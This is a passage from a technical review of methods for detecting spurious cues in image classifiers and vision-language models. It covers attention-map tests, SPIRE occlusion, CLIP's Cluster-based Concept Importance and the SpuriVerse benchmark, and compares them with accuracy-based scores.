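| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it, and the plain gradient marked it more clearly when the network ignored it. A person who saw such a map could easily mistake a normal network for one that used a shortcut. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where to look.

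Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Those who saw only predictions gave the defective classifier a median of 4. Those who also saw explanations, but had no warning about possible cues, gave it a median of 3, so they were more doubtful but did not reject it. Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction responds to a concept that the user names, so users must already suspect a cue to test for it.

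In reply, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a test with artificial explanations, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. They propose training a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network it explains has a shortcut. If the explanations contain no useful information, this classifier should be right half the time.

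For each planted cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for testing. On simple drawn shapes, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of the attention maps, depending on the cue. For pictures from the cue's class that did not contain the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. The maps therefore held information about the shortcut even when the cue was absent, though they say that people often can't see it. But they trained the classifier on networks with the same planted cue. Someone who doesn't know the cue can't build such a training set, so the result doesn't provide a way to find unknown shortcuts.

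Neither study tested Grad-CAM, so their figures don't apply directly to Attention-IoU. The mask score also improves on inspecting maps by eye, because it requires an outline of the core feature rather than a guess about the cue. If a network relied on a ship to classify a bird, the bird's score would probably fall even if nobody had suspected ships. The score could still miss a cue that overlaps the bird, and it would fall wrongly if the map marked a ship that the network ignored.

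### Covering an object and counting changed answers

An attention map can also be wrong about whether a network uses a clearly visible object. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) gives an example in which a map for "tennis racket" suggested that the network was not using the person in the picture. The network no longer detected the racket when the researchers removed the person, and it still reported a racket when they removed the racket and left the person.

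Their method, SPIRE, takes the pictures that contain both objects, covers the suspected spurious one with a grey box, and counts how often the prediction changes. For rackets and people in COCO, the prediction changed in 63% of these pictures. Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 for which the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. A person then has to decide which of these patterns are spurious, because some objects may be legitimate evidence for a class.

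The pairs would have been hard to find from the training data alone. People appeared in 54% of the pictures with toothbrushes and in 54% of all pictures, so people and toothbrushes were almost uncorrelated, yet the toothbrush predictions depended on people. Conversely, when Plumb and colleagues planted correlations between 13 pairs of objects, the networks lost little or no accuracy on balanced data for five of the pairs, even with a nearly perfect correlation.

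Accuracy on unedited photographs supports the racket result. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without people. Its accuracy on pictures of people without rackets was 99.5%, but this group was so large that it accounted for about 40% of the network's errors. Worst-group accuracy would be the 41.2% figure, which doesn't reflect those errors.

Covering one object at a time can miss cues that substitute for each other. In UrbanCars, for example, a network might use both the background and the object beside the car. If an evaluator covered only the object, the background would still match the car, and the answer would probably stay the same. SPIRE counts changed answers, so it would record no dependence on the object. A measure based on changes in the class score would be more sensitive.

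### Blocking patches inside CLIP

*Concept Regions Matter* introduces Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), a measure of which parts of an image a prediction depends on, for versions of CLIP that divide an image into square patches. Each patch has its own embedding, and a separate embedding combines information from the patches to represent the whole image. CCI groups patches with similar embeddings, so the patches showing a swan might form one cluster and those showing water another. It then blocks one cluster at a time, at every layer, so the rest of the network can't use information from those patches.

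If *s* is the picture's original similarity to a class text and *s*(k) its similarity with cluster *k* blocked, the importance of the cluster is

w(k) = (*s* − *s*(k)) / Σ (*s* − *s*(j))

where the sum runs over all clusters *j*. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "swan". Blocking the bird lowers it to 0.24, blocking the water to 0.27 and blocking the sky to 0.29. The weights are then 60%, 30% and 10%. They would be the same if all three drops were a tenth as large, so they give each cluster's relative importance but not the size of its effect. The weights are also hard to interpret if blocking a cluster raises the similarity, which makes its drop negative.

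To test CCI, the researchers gradually replaced pixels with noise, starting with those it ranked highest, and measured how fast CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell. The average accuracy during this process was 18% with CCI's ranking, 25% with the best competing method's and 34% with Grad-CAM's. Lower is better, because replacing the most important pixels should reduce accuracy the most.

They then used CCI to sort CLIP's errors. A program outlined the object in each picture, and the researchers checked whether the map for the wrong answer overlapped more with the object or with the background. They applied this to CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs that other researchers had built to study reliance on backgrounds. It has an easy set and a hard set, and CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background accounted for 6.2% of the errors in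 the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. The language model GPT-4o classified most of the errors as confusions between similar-looking animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

Background errors rose from about 2.0% to 3.4% of all pictures. That increase is less than a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the two sets. If CCI sorts the errors correctly, a large gap in accuracy between groups with different backgrounds can have little to do with the background.

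But the sorting may undercount background errors. A jaguar already looks somewhat like a cheetah, and a background typical of cheetahs could be enough to change the prediction to cheetah. The map would still lie mostly on the animal, so the method would attribute the error to the animal, even though the prediction might have been right with another background. CCI also measures similarity to only one class, while an error depends on the difference between the similarities to two classes. This distinction mattered for many of the regions in *Beyond Mean Foils*.

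The researchers also built COVAR, a benchmark in which they controlled the changes themselves. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 kinds of background, then varied the size, viewpoint and other properties of each picture. The new backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of one version of CLIP by about 24 points on average. The table shows the results for another of the 18 models they tested, a version of CLIP trained on the DataComp-1B dataset. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

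| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Share of errors due to background | Background errors as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| New background and viewpoint | 30.3% | 17.1% | 11.9% |
| New background and size | 32.6% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

Accuracy was about equally low after the changes in viewpoint and in size, but the background caused a much larger share of the errors when the size changed. An accuracy score can't reveal this difference. *Concept Regions Matter* concludes that changes in viewpoint do not greatly increase reliance on the background. This is true of the share of errors, but the proportion of pictures with a background error doubled. Part of the effect of size may come from the method, because a coarse map overlaps less with the outline of a small object even when the model is using that object.

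### Generated pictures with and without a cue

Large vision-language models that answer questions about pictures have no fixed list of classes from which to form groups. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for spurious cues in a model's errors. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious cue might explain, and people checked its suggestions, which left 194 cases. In a typical case, ski poles might lead a model to say that a walking person is skiing.

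For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same question and correct answer. The researchers kept a case if any of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. The remaining 124 cases form the SpuriVerse benchmark.

With ten pictures on each side, 30 points is a difference of three pictures. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half the time, the cue would pass this test by chance about 13% of the time. With three models making independent errors, the probability of it passing on at least one would be about 35%. The pass rate was 64%, so many of the cues probably do have an effect, but some of the 124 may have passed by chance.

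The researchers then tested 15 models. On the original pictures, the best accuracy was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On generated pictures with the cue, accuracy ranged from 23% to 51%, and on ordinary questions from the same sources it ranged from 64% to 85%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't show how current models perform.

Yang, Lee and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the cues, but the main results don't isolate the cues' effect. GPT-4o got the original questions wrong, and other models may find them hard for the same reasons. Ordinary questions differ from them in many ways besides the cue. The generated pictures without the cue would be a better comparison, but the researchers used them to select the cases, and the main table leaves them out. Some cases also don't fit the usual definition of a shortcut. For example, a model that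 mistakes a mannequin for a person is failing to recognise an object rather than relying on something beside it.

After training on the generated pictures with cues, one version of Llama improved from 41.6% to 80.0% on original pictures with cues that were not in its training data, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. The researchers suggest that models may need shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. Another explanation is that the training taught the model to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong in these cases but is usually right elsewhere. Plumb and colleagues had avoided this problem by making the object and the cue unrelated in their training data instead of reversing the link between them.

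### Are edited pictures a fair test?

If a prediction changes when a grey rectangle covers a person, the cause may be the rectangle rather than the person's absence, because networks learn from ordinary photographs, which rarely contain large grey rectangles. An evaluator could check this by covering an equally large area that doesn't contain a person.

Edits can also become cues themselves. Plumb and colleagues point out that if every training picture with a grey box contained a racket, a network could learn that grey boxes indicate rackets. They also note that a network trained on one type of edit can easily do well on a test that uses the same type, so they evaluated their training method mainly on unedited photographs.

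Natural photographs are normal input, but those with and without people also differ in other ways, such as the size of the racket or the location. An edited picture differs from its original only by the edit. The two kinds of evidence are therefore stronger together, and for the tennis racket they agree.

CCI avoids grey boxes by blocking patches inside the network instead of changing the pixels. *Concept Regions Matter* says that this preserves the kind of input the network was trained on, which is true of the pixels. But CLIP was not trained with blocked patches either, so its internal state may still be unusual. The main test of CCI's accuracy also replaced pixels with noise, so it gave the network input unlike its training images, which CCI was meant to avoid.

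SpuriVerse generates both pictures in a comparison, so any general effect of artificial images should apply to both. But it generates them separately from two descriptions, so they may differ in layout or lighting as well as in the cue. Using ten pictures on each side averages out some of these differences. Editing the cue into a fixed picture would control for them better.

The objection is weakest when the edit adds something that appeared in the training images. The hospital tag in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues is an example, because the networks that relied on it were trained on many X-rays that had it. To make such an edit, the evaluator must already know the cue.

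The table compares these tests with the two accuracy scores.

| Test | What it scores | Annotations needed | Shortcuts it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy among groups of whole pictures | Class and attribute labels for every test picture | Any labelled cue that lowers accuracy in a group, including cues with no location | Other differences between groups can lower it, and it can stay high when a cue has no label or costs little accuracy |
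| Region worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy among groups of boxes | A labelled box for each object | Confusion of a spurious object with a class | A correctly labelled object can still cause the wrong answer for the whole picture |
| Attention-IoU, mask score | Overlap between an attention map and the core feature | Outlines of the core feature | Cues outside the core feature, even unsuspected ones | It can fall when a model uses only part of the core feature, and it misses cues that overlap that feature |
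| Attention-IoU, heatmap score | Overlap between the maps for two attributes | Training labels for both attributes | Use of the same places for the class and a labelled attribute | Different features in the same place look like a shortcut |
| SPIRE | Share of predictions that change when a box covers an object | Object labels and outlines | Reliance on a particular object | The box itself can change the answer, and another cue can hide the effect |
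| Cluster-based Concept Importance | Relative drop in similarity when CLIP can't use a group of patches | None for the map, object outlines for sorting errors | Reliance on a visible region, including the background | It can blame the object when object and background cause an error together |
| SpuriVerse | Accuracy on questions about pictures with a misleading cue | Correct answers and cues that people have checked | Cues that a text can describe and a generator can draw | Ordinary questions differ in more than the cue, and some cues may have passed selection by chance |
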